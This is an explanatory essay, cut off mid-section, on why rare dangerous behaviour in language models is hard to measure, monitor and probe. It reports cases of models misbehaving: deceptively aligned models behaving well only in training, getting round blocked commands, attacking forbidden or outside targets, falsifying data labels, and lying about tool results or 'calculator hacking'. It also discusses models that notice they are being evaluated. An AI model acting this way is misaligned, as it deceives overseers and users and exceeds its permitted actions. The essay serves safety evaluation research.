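# How the rarity of dangerous behaviour weakens AI evaluation, interpretability and monitoring

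## What it means for a dangerous behaviour to be rare

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often. Companies offer these models as chatbots and as agents, which run code, edit files and operate other software with little supervision. Occasionally a model does something dangerous, such as explaining how to make a poison gas, deleting a production database, or misleading its developers about what it is doing. Such behaviour is uncommon after safety training. This is good for users, but it makes the behaviour harder to find, measure or catch, because most methods for doing so need examples of it.

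Developers train models to lower their average error, which barely changes when a model goes badly wrong on one input in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) attributes rare bad outputs to this averaging. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a more worrying cause, which is that a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims might misbehave very rarely, or only when it judges that nobody will catch it.

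### The tools and the terms

In an evaluation, someone gives the model a set of inputs, and a grader (a person, a classifier or another model) labels each output as a failure or not. If the inputs occur as they would in real use, the test is representative, and the share of failures estimates how often the model fails in real use. If the testers pick inputs because they expect failures, the test is targeted. Red-teaming is an intensive form of targeted testing in which people or other models search for inputs that make the model fail.

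Other tools examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum, that researchers train on activations to detect one property, such as dishonesty. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent will match one concept that a person can name.

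A monitor scores a deployed model's inputs, outputs, actions or activations and raises alerts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes separate classifiers on inputs and outputs as standard for the most advanced models, and presents probes as a promising alternative because text classifiers add delay and use extra computing power. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reads each session after it ends, including the model's reasoning, and sends suspicious sessions to human reviewers (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*).

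The base rate is the share of cases in which the behaviour or concept of interest is present. Those cases are called positive examples, or positives, and the rest are negatives. A base rate needs a unit, such as a message or a session, because the same model can have a different rate for each. If one message in a million is a failure and a session has a hundred messages, then roughly one session in ten thousand contains a failure.

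Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 sessions, of which 100 are positive. It flags 90 of the positives and 9 of the 900 negatives. Its true positive rate, or recall, is the share of positives it flags, here 90%. Its false positive rate is the share of negatives it flags, here 1%. Its precision is the share of flagged sessions that are positive, here 90 out of 99, or 91%. Precision depends on the base rate as well as the monitor, and it falls steeply when positives are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector of hijacked agents raised about twelve false alerts for every true one at a base rate of 2%.

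### Why rare is not negligible

Let e be the probability that a single query ends in a failure, and let n be the number of queries. If failures are independent, the chance that all n queries pass without one is (1 − e)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − e)^n.

If the probability of failure per query, e, is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.1% over a thousand queries, the size of a decent evaluation. Over a million queries it is 63%. Over a billion, the expected number of failures is a thousand, and the chance of having none is less than 10^-400.

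The expected number of failures, n × e, is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example of a million queries a day with a one-in-a-million failure rate, and in a footnote equates the chance of a failure with n × e = 1. The two are close only when n × e is well below 1. A deployment that averages one failure a day will have no failures on about 37% of days.

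Real traffic also violates the independence assumption. A person who finds a trick that works will use it again and may tell others, so failures come in clusters. For the same average rate, clustering makes days without failures more likely and raises the average number of failures on the remaining days. It doesn't change the expected number of failures overall, which is one reason to start with that number.

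Deployment scale, the number of queries a model handles in real use, turns these small probabilities into events. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, from the United Nations University, reports that ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. At that volume, a failure in one message per million would have occurred about 2,500 times a day. Whether that matters depends on the failure. Rude replies at that rate are a nuisance, but for some kinds of help with weapons, even one success may be too many.

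### Rare triggers, rare outputs and scarce examples

A behaviour can be rare because it has rare triggers, meaning that the model behaves well on nearly every prompt but fails dependably on a handful of odd ones. It can also be rare because it is a rare output, meaning that many prompts can produce it, each with a tiny probability. Rare outputs occur because the model samples its tokens at random, so the same question can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that it produces the behaviour.

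Two invented models show how much an average rate can conceal. They receive the same traffic, with every query as likely as any other.

| | Rare trigger | Rare output |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | One query in a million fails every time | Every query fails one time in a million |
| Average failure rate | One in a million | One in a million |
| Chance of any failure in a million random queries, one answer each | 63% | 63% |
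| Asking again after a failure | Fails again | Almost certainly passes |
| Ten thousand answers to one random query | Almost certainly no failure; on a trigger, ten thousand | About a 1% chance of at least one failure |
| Who can exploit it | Anyone who finds a trigger or hears of one | Anyone who can ask about a million times and recognise a success |

A representative test that takes one answer per query cannot distinguish the rare-trigger model from the rare-output model, however large the test is, because the number of failures follows the same distribution in both. Repeating a failed query does distinguish them, since the rare-trigger model will fail again and the rare-output model almost certainly won't. Jones and colleagues define three measures, the first two of which separate the models. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n sampled queries. It is 1 for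 the rare-trigger model if the sample contains a trigger, and one in a million for the rare-output model at any n. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of one half, it is one in a million for the rare-trigger model and zero for the rare-output model. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of the n queries gets a single answer, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. Averaged over samples of queries, it is the same for both models.

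This difference also determines which remedy can work. If the trigger is rare, evaluators have to search across inputs. In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the model always outputs its most likely token, so only the input varies randomly. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead holds the prompt fixed and estimates how often random sampling of the model's output leads to a failure. The first approach misses harmful answers that are never the most likely ones, and the second covers only one prompt.

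Real models mix the two kinds of rarity. Elicitation probabilities differ from query to query, and Angell and colleagues found that queries that look safe when asked once often produce a harmful answer when repeated thousands of times. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes a hypothetical jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, that looks ineffective after thousands of attempts in an evaluation but works after a million in deployment. Either kind of rarity could explain that result.

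A shortage of examples in the data a tool learns from is a separate problem, because the concept may be quite common where the tool will be used. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives a harmless example from a collection of bird photographs. Very few of the pictures show purple underparts, and the SAE did not learn a latent for them. Sampling repeatedly from a model would not have helped, because the SAE needed more pictures of purple underparts. A developer who wants a probe for deception is in a similar position if the company's records hold millions of honest conversations and three confirmed lies.

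### The expected number of positives

All of these difficulties depend on the expected number of positives in a sample, which is N × b for N cases with base rate b. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. An evaluation of a million prompts has an expected 0.01 such prompts, so it will probably contain none. A deployment of ten billion prompts with the same base rate has about a hundred.

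Estimation depends on this product because random counts of rare events vary by about the square root of their expected value. With a hundred expected failures, the count will typically be off by ten or so, and the estimated rate by about 10%. With one expected failure, the test could easily find zero, one, two or three, which give very different estimates of the model's failure rate. When the expected number is well below one, most tests find no failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method of replaying real conversations with a new model, and puts the method's limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages.

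Learning depends on the same number. An SAE learns by small corrections averaged over many inputs, and a latent's direction gets a useful correction only when its concept is present. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that, for an isolated feature active with probability ρ, the average correction shrinks by the factor ρ. The average correction for a concept found in one token per million is therefore a thousand times smaller than for one found in one token per thousand. Rarity can also hinder the training of tools meant to deal with it. Yang and colleagues considered training a helper model to recognise when an output is drifting towards a failure, but pointed out that the helper would need failures to learn from. At a failure probability of μ, ordinary sampling produces one failure per 1/μ runs on average, so building the helper is as hard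 as the original task.

Rarity also makes it harder to calibrate a probe or monitor, which means choosing the score above which it raises an alert. Developers have plenty of negatives, so they can measure the false positive rate precisely. But with five known positives, the measured true positive rate can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, and every positive set aside for this check is one fewer for training. Tyagi and Heimersheim set aside no positives for tuning in their main experiments, arguing that a developer with a handful of real cases could not spare any.

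Researchers with too few positives can increase the sample size N, which takes proportionally more effort, or raise the base rate within the sample. Red-teaming and adding extra positives to a training set both raise the base rate. Learning from the enriched sample takes much less effort, but its failure rate no longer matches the rate in real use, and converting one rate to the other requires further information about how the sample was produced. Researchers can also study near misses instead of positives if they assume that near misses and failures follow the same pattern.

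### A rate belongs to a distribution of inputs

Both e and b depend on the inputs a model receives as well as on the model. ARC makes this explicit by defining the quantity of interest as the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, where x is an input drawn from a distribution D, M is the model, and C is a test that checks the model's output for the behaviour. Changing D can change this probability by any amount, even if the model stays the same.

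When Angell and colleagues made small changes to the wording of harmful queries, without attempting a jailbreak, the probability of a harmful answer sometimes shifted by several orders of magnitude. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated artificial prompts in several ways and measured how often models produced very long or repetitive output. Their estimates varied substantially with the source of the prompts, and they warn against treating any of them as the rate in real use.

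An ordinary product launch can change D too. OpenAI notes that past conversations may not match how people use a more capable model, or the same model after it gains a new tool. Attackers change D on purpose. A trigger that appears in one query per million stays that rare only while people send it by accident. Once somebody posts it on a forum, its share of traffic depends on how often readers choose to send it, and the failure rate is 100% for a person who sends nothing else. A low average rate is therefore fair evidence about accidents but weak evidence about misuse. Red-teaming can prove that failure is possible by finding a prompt that breaks the model, but it doesn't show how often failure happens.

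A detector's false positive rate also depends on the harmless examples used to measure it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that an alert threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that on a new set of prompts its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful.

The hardest case is a model that reacts to the difference between distributions. ARC describes a deceptively aligned model as one that looks for clues about whether it is in training or deployment, and behaves well only in training. If such a model can recognise a test, its failure rate on test inputs may be zero, in which case more inputs of the same kind would not reveal the dangerous behaviour.

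## What a safety test with few or no failures shows

Suppose that testers draw inputs at random from real use, that the model behaves the same way under test as in real use, and that the grader makes no mistakes. A test without failures then makes a high failure rate unlikely, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. The more runs the test includes, the lower the failure rates it makes unlikely.

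### The rule of three

If each of n independent runs fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so taking logarithms of both sides gives np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. The bound is therefore about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues advise surgeons to remember it when they read of an operation with a complication rate of zero.

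| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 2,800 | 0.107% | 1,070 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model whose true failure rate equals the bound would have no failures in the test one time in twenty. This does not mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

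Some authors use a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end and so raises the upper end to about 3.7/n. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower end is little use for rare harms. It stays at zero until the test finds a failure, which can take a very large number of samples.

A test with a few failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but a higher one. With one failure in n runs, the one-sided bound is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. To rule out rates above 0.1%, a developer therefore needs about 3,000 runs with no failures, 4,700 with one, or 6,300 with two.

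### How many runs it takes to measure a rate

An upper bound may be enough to approve a model, but it is not an estimate of the failure rate. Because a count of rare failures varies by about the square root of its expected value, np, the estimate has a relative standard error of r = √(np)/np = 1/√(np), and so

n ≈ 1/(p × r²).

Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a relative error of 30% takes 1/(0.00001 × 0.09), or about 1.1 million, runs. Whatever the failure rate, the expected number of failures is 1/r², where r is the relative error, so a 30% error corresponds to about 11 failures. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 failures, which at this rate means ten million runs.

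Ruling out failure rates above one in 100,000 takes fewer runs, about 300,000 without a failure. But a model whose true failure rate is one in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of passing that test, while a model that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. To prove such a bound, developers need either a model that fails much less often than the bound allows or a much larger test.

### Zeros and near-zeros in published tests

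*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate rare failure rates and collects several examples from published tests. One comes from the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for OpenAI's o1. OpenAI applied a deception monitor to o1's answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts, and the monitor flagged 0.17% of them. That is about 170 answers, enough to put the rate of flags between 0.14% and 0.20% with 95% confidence. Sampling error matters less here than how many of the flags were correct and how closely the synthetic prompts resemble what users ask.

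In 2025, Schoen and colleagues studied training models not to scheme, that is, not to covertly pursue aims of their own. They found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of their specially trained version of o4-mini, an OpenAI model, according to Reichherzer and colleagues. By the rule of three, the true rate of misgrading could still be as high as 0.11%, or about one run in 930.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a zero that is harder to interpret. In the test, a second model blocks a command as unsafe, and the model under test fails if it then tries something similar or looks for a way round the block. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra made no such attempt. The text of the card doesn't give the number of runs, but it reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a gap in the blocking system in 0.3% of cases, and a percentage that rounds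 to 0.3 requires at least 286 runs. If GPT-6 Astra also had only 286 runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 1%.

The same card describes a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, that does give the counts. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, which puts the rate between about 0.10% and 0.27%. Apollo also ran 20,000 trials with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and found no falsified labels. The upper bound on the rate in those trials is 0.015%. This zero is informative because it can be compared with the 17 failures. If the explanation made no difference, the chance that all 17 would fall in the 10,000 runs without it is (1/3)^17, or about one in 130 million.

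Apollo nevertheless warned against drawing strong conclusions from the low rates, partly because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning often included statements that it might be under evaluation. Such statements appeared in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting.

### Why two perfect scores cannot produce a ranking

Reichherzer and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on writing a line of code that compares two secret tokens. The safe version takes the same time whether or not the tokens match, while an ordinary comparison can leak information through its timing. They also tested a copy with extra training to write the safe version. Two thousand runs of each model typically produced no failures, so both had the same upper bound of 0.15% on their failure rate, with no evidence about which was better. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand runs in total to confirm that the training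 had reduced failures.

A small difference in failure counts is weak evidence that one model is safer than another. Suppose two models have the same true failure rate and the same number of runs. Each failure is then equally likely to come from either model, so the chance that k failures all come from one of them is 2 × (1/2)^k. This is 6% for five failures and 3% for six, so the difference between zero failures and five is not statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

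The GPT-6 Astra card has a tie of this kind. OpenAI placed four models in simulated workplaces and counted destructive actions. With instructions about when to ask for the user's approval, all four scored 0.0%. Without them, GPT-6 Astra still scored 0.0%, but the three older models scored between 2.4% and 2.9%. The instructions may have made all four equally safe in this respect, or they may have made the test too easy to show a difference. Rounding could also hide a difference, because a printed 0.0% can stand for any rate below 0.05%.

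When two models both have no failures, comparing their upper bounds doesn't show which is safer, because the bounds depend only on how many times each model was tested. No failures in 300 runs gives a bound of 1%, and no failures in 3,000 runs gives a bound of 0.1%. It is also a mistake to compare one model's bound with another's observed rate. A model with no failures in 100 runs has a bound of 3%, so it would look worse than a model with two failures in 100 runs, which has an observed rate of 2%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that doctors can make this kind of incoherent comparison when they use the rule of three to choose between treatments.

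### Runs that are not independent

The rule of three applies to independent runs, and many evaluations have far fewer of these than the total they report. Testers often write a few dozen scenarios and run each one many times, or ask a model to produce hundreds of variations on one idea. If the tested model behaves safely in one run, it will probably behave safely in similar runs too, so each extra run adds little information.

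For N runs in groups of m, statisticians approximate the effective sample size as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same group. Take an invented test with 28 scenarios and 100 runs of each. If ρ is 0, the 2,800 runs all count and the bound is 0.11%. If ρ is 0.2, they are worth about 135 independent runs and the bound rises to 2.2%. If ρ is 1, as it would be for a model with rare triggers that always fails on a given scenario or never does, there are only 28 independent observations and the bound is about 10%.

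A tester cannot estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because every outcome is the same. The tester has to estimate it from another model or another test, or assume a value. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that a perfect record can justify less confidence than a record with some failures. A long run without failures may mean that the software is reliable, or that the tests were so alike that they amounted to one test. Scattered failures make the second explanation less likely.

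### Rates for chosen scenarios

A failure rate from a targeted test, however precise, applies only to the scenarios the testers chose. Gray Swan, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 selected prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. According to the system card, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra resists these attacks better. To estimate how often attacks succeed in real use, one would also need to know how often attackers try, how many attempts they make and how their methods compare with Gray Swan's. OpenAI says the error rates from several of its own tests don't represent ordinary traffic.

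If w is the share of real traffic that resembles the chosen scenarios, the overall failure rate is

w × (rate in the chosen scenarios) + (1 − w) × (rate everywhere else).

A test with no failures bounds the failure rate in the chosen scenarios, but it does not bound w or the failure rate elsewhere. If the scenarios are the hardest the model will encounter, finding no failures is more reassuring than it would be on ordinary traffic, but testers seldom know that they have found the hardest ones.

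A perfect score on one safety test may not extend to a similar test, as two tests of GPT-6 Astra show. In OpenAI's honeypot test, models had to solve extremely difficult hacking exercises while an easier but forbidden target was available. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result covers only two planted services and is limited evidence about other tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute also gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises, but in its simulation the internet appeared to be accessible by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. The model often considered that the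 setting might be a simulation, so these rates may not carry over to real use.

### When the grader's mistakes outnumber the failures

The true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) apply to graders as well as monitors. A grader flags some true failures and some harmless outputs, so

measured rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

Suppose a model's true failure rate is one in 100,000 outputs, and the grader flags 90% of failures and 0.1% of harmless outputs. A million outputs contain about 10 failures. The grader flags 9 of them, along with about 1,000 harmless outputs, so the measured failure rate is 0.101%, about 100 times the true rate. A model that never failed would have almost the same measured rate, 0.1%.

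Solving the equation for p gives

p = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, which epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes it among the methods for correcting failure rates when the grader is a language model. It recovers p exactly in the example only because the error rates are exact. If the tester believed the FPR was 0.00099 instead of 0.001, the estimate of p would double, and at 0.00101 it would be negative. Negative estimates are a known defect of the method, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) discusses for medical tests.

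This is hard to avoid. According to the sample-size formula, measuring an FPR of 0.001 to within 1% takes about ten million outputs known to be harmless. Even if the tester knew the FPR exactly, random variation in the number of false flags would obscure the few true ones. Estimating p to within 30% would then take about 140 million outputs, compared with 1.1 million for a grader that makes no mistakes. The TPR is also hard to measure, because a random sample contains only one failure per 100,000 outputs.

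*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the TPR is barely higher than the FPR. Reusing error rates measured on one model's outputs for another model also requires assuming that the grader has the same error rates on both. That assumption might well be false if the new model writes more persuasively than the old one.

OpenAI's monitor for coding agents has a severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI reports that every flag at this level has been a false alarm, except in artificial tests of the monitor. If OpenAI had published the rate of these flags in real use without checking them, the rate would have measured only the monitor's mistakes.

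If reviewers are reliable, having them check every flag removes most false positives. In the example, they would read about 1,009 outputs to find 9 failures and would still miss the one the grader did not flag. With a weaker grader, missed failures become the main source of error. If the grader flags nothing in n runs, the rule of three bounds p × TPR rather than p, so the bound on p is about 3/(n × TPR). For 2,800 runs and a TPR of 0.2, this is 0.54% instead of 0.11%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a grader, a language model that checked agents handling customer transactions. It caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect and reported none on one set of conversations. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from this grader was uninformative about the true rate. The paper's measure of recall counted kinds of defect rather than individual messages, so it could not be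 used to correct the rate reliably.

Grader error distorts the difference between two models' failure rates less than it distorts each rate. If the grader has the same error rates on both models, subtracting one measured rate from the other cancels the false positives and leaves (TPR − FPR) × (p₁ − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the true failure rates. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) uses this algebra to compare sets of candidate drugs. False positives do not cancel in a ratio. With the grader in the example, a model that fails once in 100,000 runs has a measured rate less than 1% higher than that of a model that fails once in a million, although its true rate is ten times as high.

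Repeated random resampling can account for clustered samples and grader error together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The researchers resampled their 82 papers 10,000 times, keeping comments on the same paper together, and each time also redrew the grader's error rates before applying the correction. The spread of the results reflected both sources of uncertainty. But resampling cannot create a failure that is absent from the data, so a test with no failures still needs a bound like the rule of three.

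### The argument about ultra-reliable software

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced these problems long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system would run for an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Waiting for one failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with ten thousand.

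Researchers also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing, even if the trend continued that far.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. For a system with one input a month and tests lasting a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Language models resemble this exception in one respect, because testers can run many copies at once. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion queries takes three billion runs without a failure. Those runs would be expensive but would not take a million years, since ChatGPT users sent about three billion messages in 29 hours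 in mid-2025.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and that this makes doubts about the test set-up and its "oracle" (the software engineer's term for a grader) more important. A grader with a false positive rate of 0.001 would raise about three million false flags in three billion runs.

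### How much prior evidence can add

The usual reply is that engineers judge a system by its design, the performance of similar systems and what they have proved about its parts, as well as by testing. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results by starting from a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each failure rate was before the test.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, favoured this approach but showed that it helps little when the required reliability is extremely high. They calculated that if an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%.

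They then asked what an observer must believe beforehand to conclude, after a system has run for a thousand hours without failure, that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, the observer must have put that chance at 45.8% before the test, so the test raised it by about four percentage points.

The same calculation works for model queries. One common type of prior has the same effect as adding B imaginary runs without a failure to the n real ones, which changes the upper bound from 3/n to about 3/(B + n). Claiming a rate below one in a million after 2,800 real runs requires a B of about three million, so the real runs provide less than 0.1% of the evidence.

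With other priors, the same test seems to be much stronger evidence of safety. Suppose two assessors each gave a model a 50% chance of never failing, then saw no failures in 2,800 runs. The first had assumed that if the model did fail, every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. That assessor should now be 99.96% sure that the model never fails, because most of those rates would have produced failures in the test. The second had assumed that if the model did fail, it would do so once in 100,000 runs. That assessor should be only 50.7% sure, because a model with that failure rate would probably pass the test too. The test result does not settle which prior was better.

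There are two schools of thought about which priors to use. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that statisticians should use all the information they have and be candid about it. It points out that supposedly neutral priors conflict when there are no failures, and that cautious upper bounds can lead to bad decisions when people use them in further calculations. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, instead considers a collection of priors and reports the least favourable conclusion. This is safer when assessors can defend only a few general beliefs, but it can leave them able to conclude very little. Salako and Zhao found that testing is futile under this approach if assessors start with too little confidence, because even favourable results eventually reduce confidence that the system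 is reliable enough.

For language models, conservatism seems the better default when the feared behaviour is new, because there is little experience to base a prior on. A good record with earlier systems is only modest evidence. If we start with no opinion about a method and it produces n acceptable systems out of n, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will be acceptable at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve, and the calculation assumes that the new system resembles the old ones.

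Their alternative was to design the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on ultra-reliable software. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, assessors could never assume a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, which meant adding separate safety mechanisms. Multiplying the failure rates of such mechanisms is justified only if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions of a program that vote on each output. Each version fails once in 10,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If they instead fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably reveal nothing, and engineers who assumed independence would underestimate the rate of joint failure about 300-fold.

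## Replaying real conversations to predict failure rates

A targeted test cannot by itself give a failure rate for real use, so in June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, takes conversations that people had with an earlier model and has the new model write the next reply.

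### How deployment simulation works

The developers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the earlier model. They delete everything after the chosen message, which leaves a prefix of each conversation. The unreleased model then writes one reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.

Next, an automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. The developers add any that matter to their list of categories, then freeze the grading instructions for every category. The predicted rate for each category is the share of replies that its grader flags. The developers don't need to convert this share, because the prefixes are a random sample of real use. After release, the developers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with their predictions. They also audit these conversations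 for kinds of misbehaviour missing from the list.

The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it cannot show how the new model's answer would have changed the rest of the conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. This result is less reassuring for deliberate misuse, because a person may adapt to each refusal.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 categories of behaviour, including hateful content, help with violent crime and lying about a tool's results. They left out temporary chats, corporate accounts, conversations with attachments, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who plan to misuse a model have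 some reason to choose temporary chats or withhold their data, so the measured rates may understate misuse.

### How accurate the predictions were

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a targeted test made of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 comparisons between successive models, the observed rate of one type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), while the targeted test did so in 7 (54%).

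Three of the targeted test's six misses concerned extremist content. In those comparisons it found no failures in either the old or the new model, so it predicted no change. Without them the gap is much smaller, with the simulation right in 9 of 10 comparisons and the targeted test in 7 of 10.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared the simulation with the simple assumption that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. Some of the results, in flagged replies per 100,000, were:

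| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation beat the previous-rate assumption in 11 of the 20 categories. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the other 9. Its average score was slightly worse. The score for each category was

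−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the predicted rate and K is the number of flagged replies among N. Lower scores are better. Because every flagged reply counts equally, common behaviours dominate the average. The simulation lost more ground to the previous-rate assumption by underestimating fabricated facts 2.5-fold than by underestimating calculator hacking 21-fold. Its 3.5-fold underestimate for extremist content made almost no difference. The average score is therefore a poor guide to how well the method predicts the rarest behaviours.

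Across 60 predictions for three models, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Reusing an earlier model's rates can also give a high correlation, because common behaviours tend to stay common and rare ones rare. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The typical size of the errors is more informative. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so the prediction might be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000 when the true rate is 10.

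Williams and colleagues registered a first set of predictions for GPT-5.4 before the model's release in March 2026. They replaced it in April, after improving the replay system but before looking at the results. After seeing them, they corrected two errors in the baseline figures. In the final analysis, the simulation predicted rates more accurately than the targeted test in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.047, but they say this result should not count as confirmatory.

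Agreement between the predicted and observed rates is also little evidence that the grader is accurate, because both rates rely on the same grader. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 20,000, it adds about 5 per 100,000 to both rates, enough to account for all the extremist content observed in GPT-5.4's replies.

### Why the simulation underestimated calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. The audit would have found it before GPT-5.1's release. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the researchers observed 35.2.

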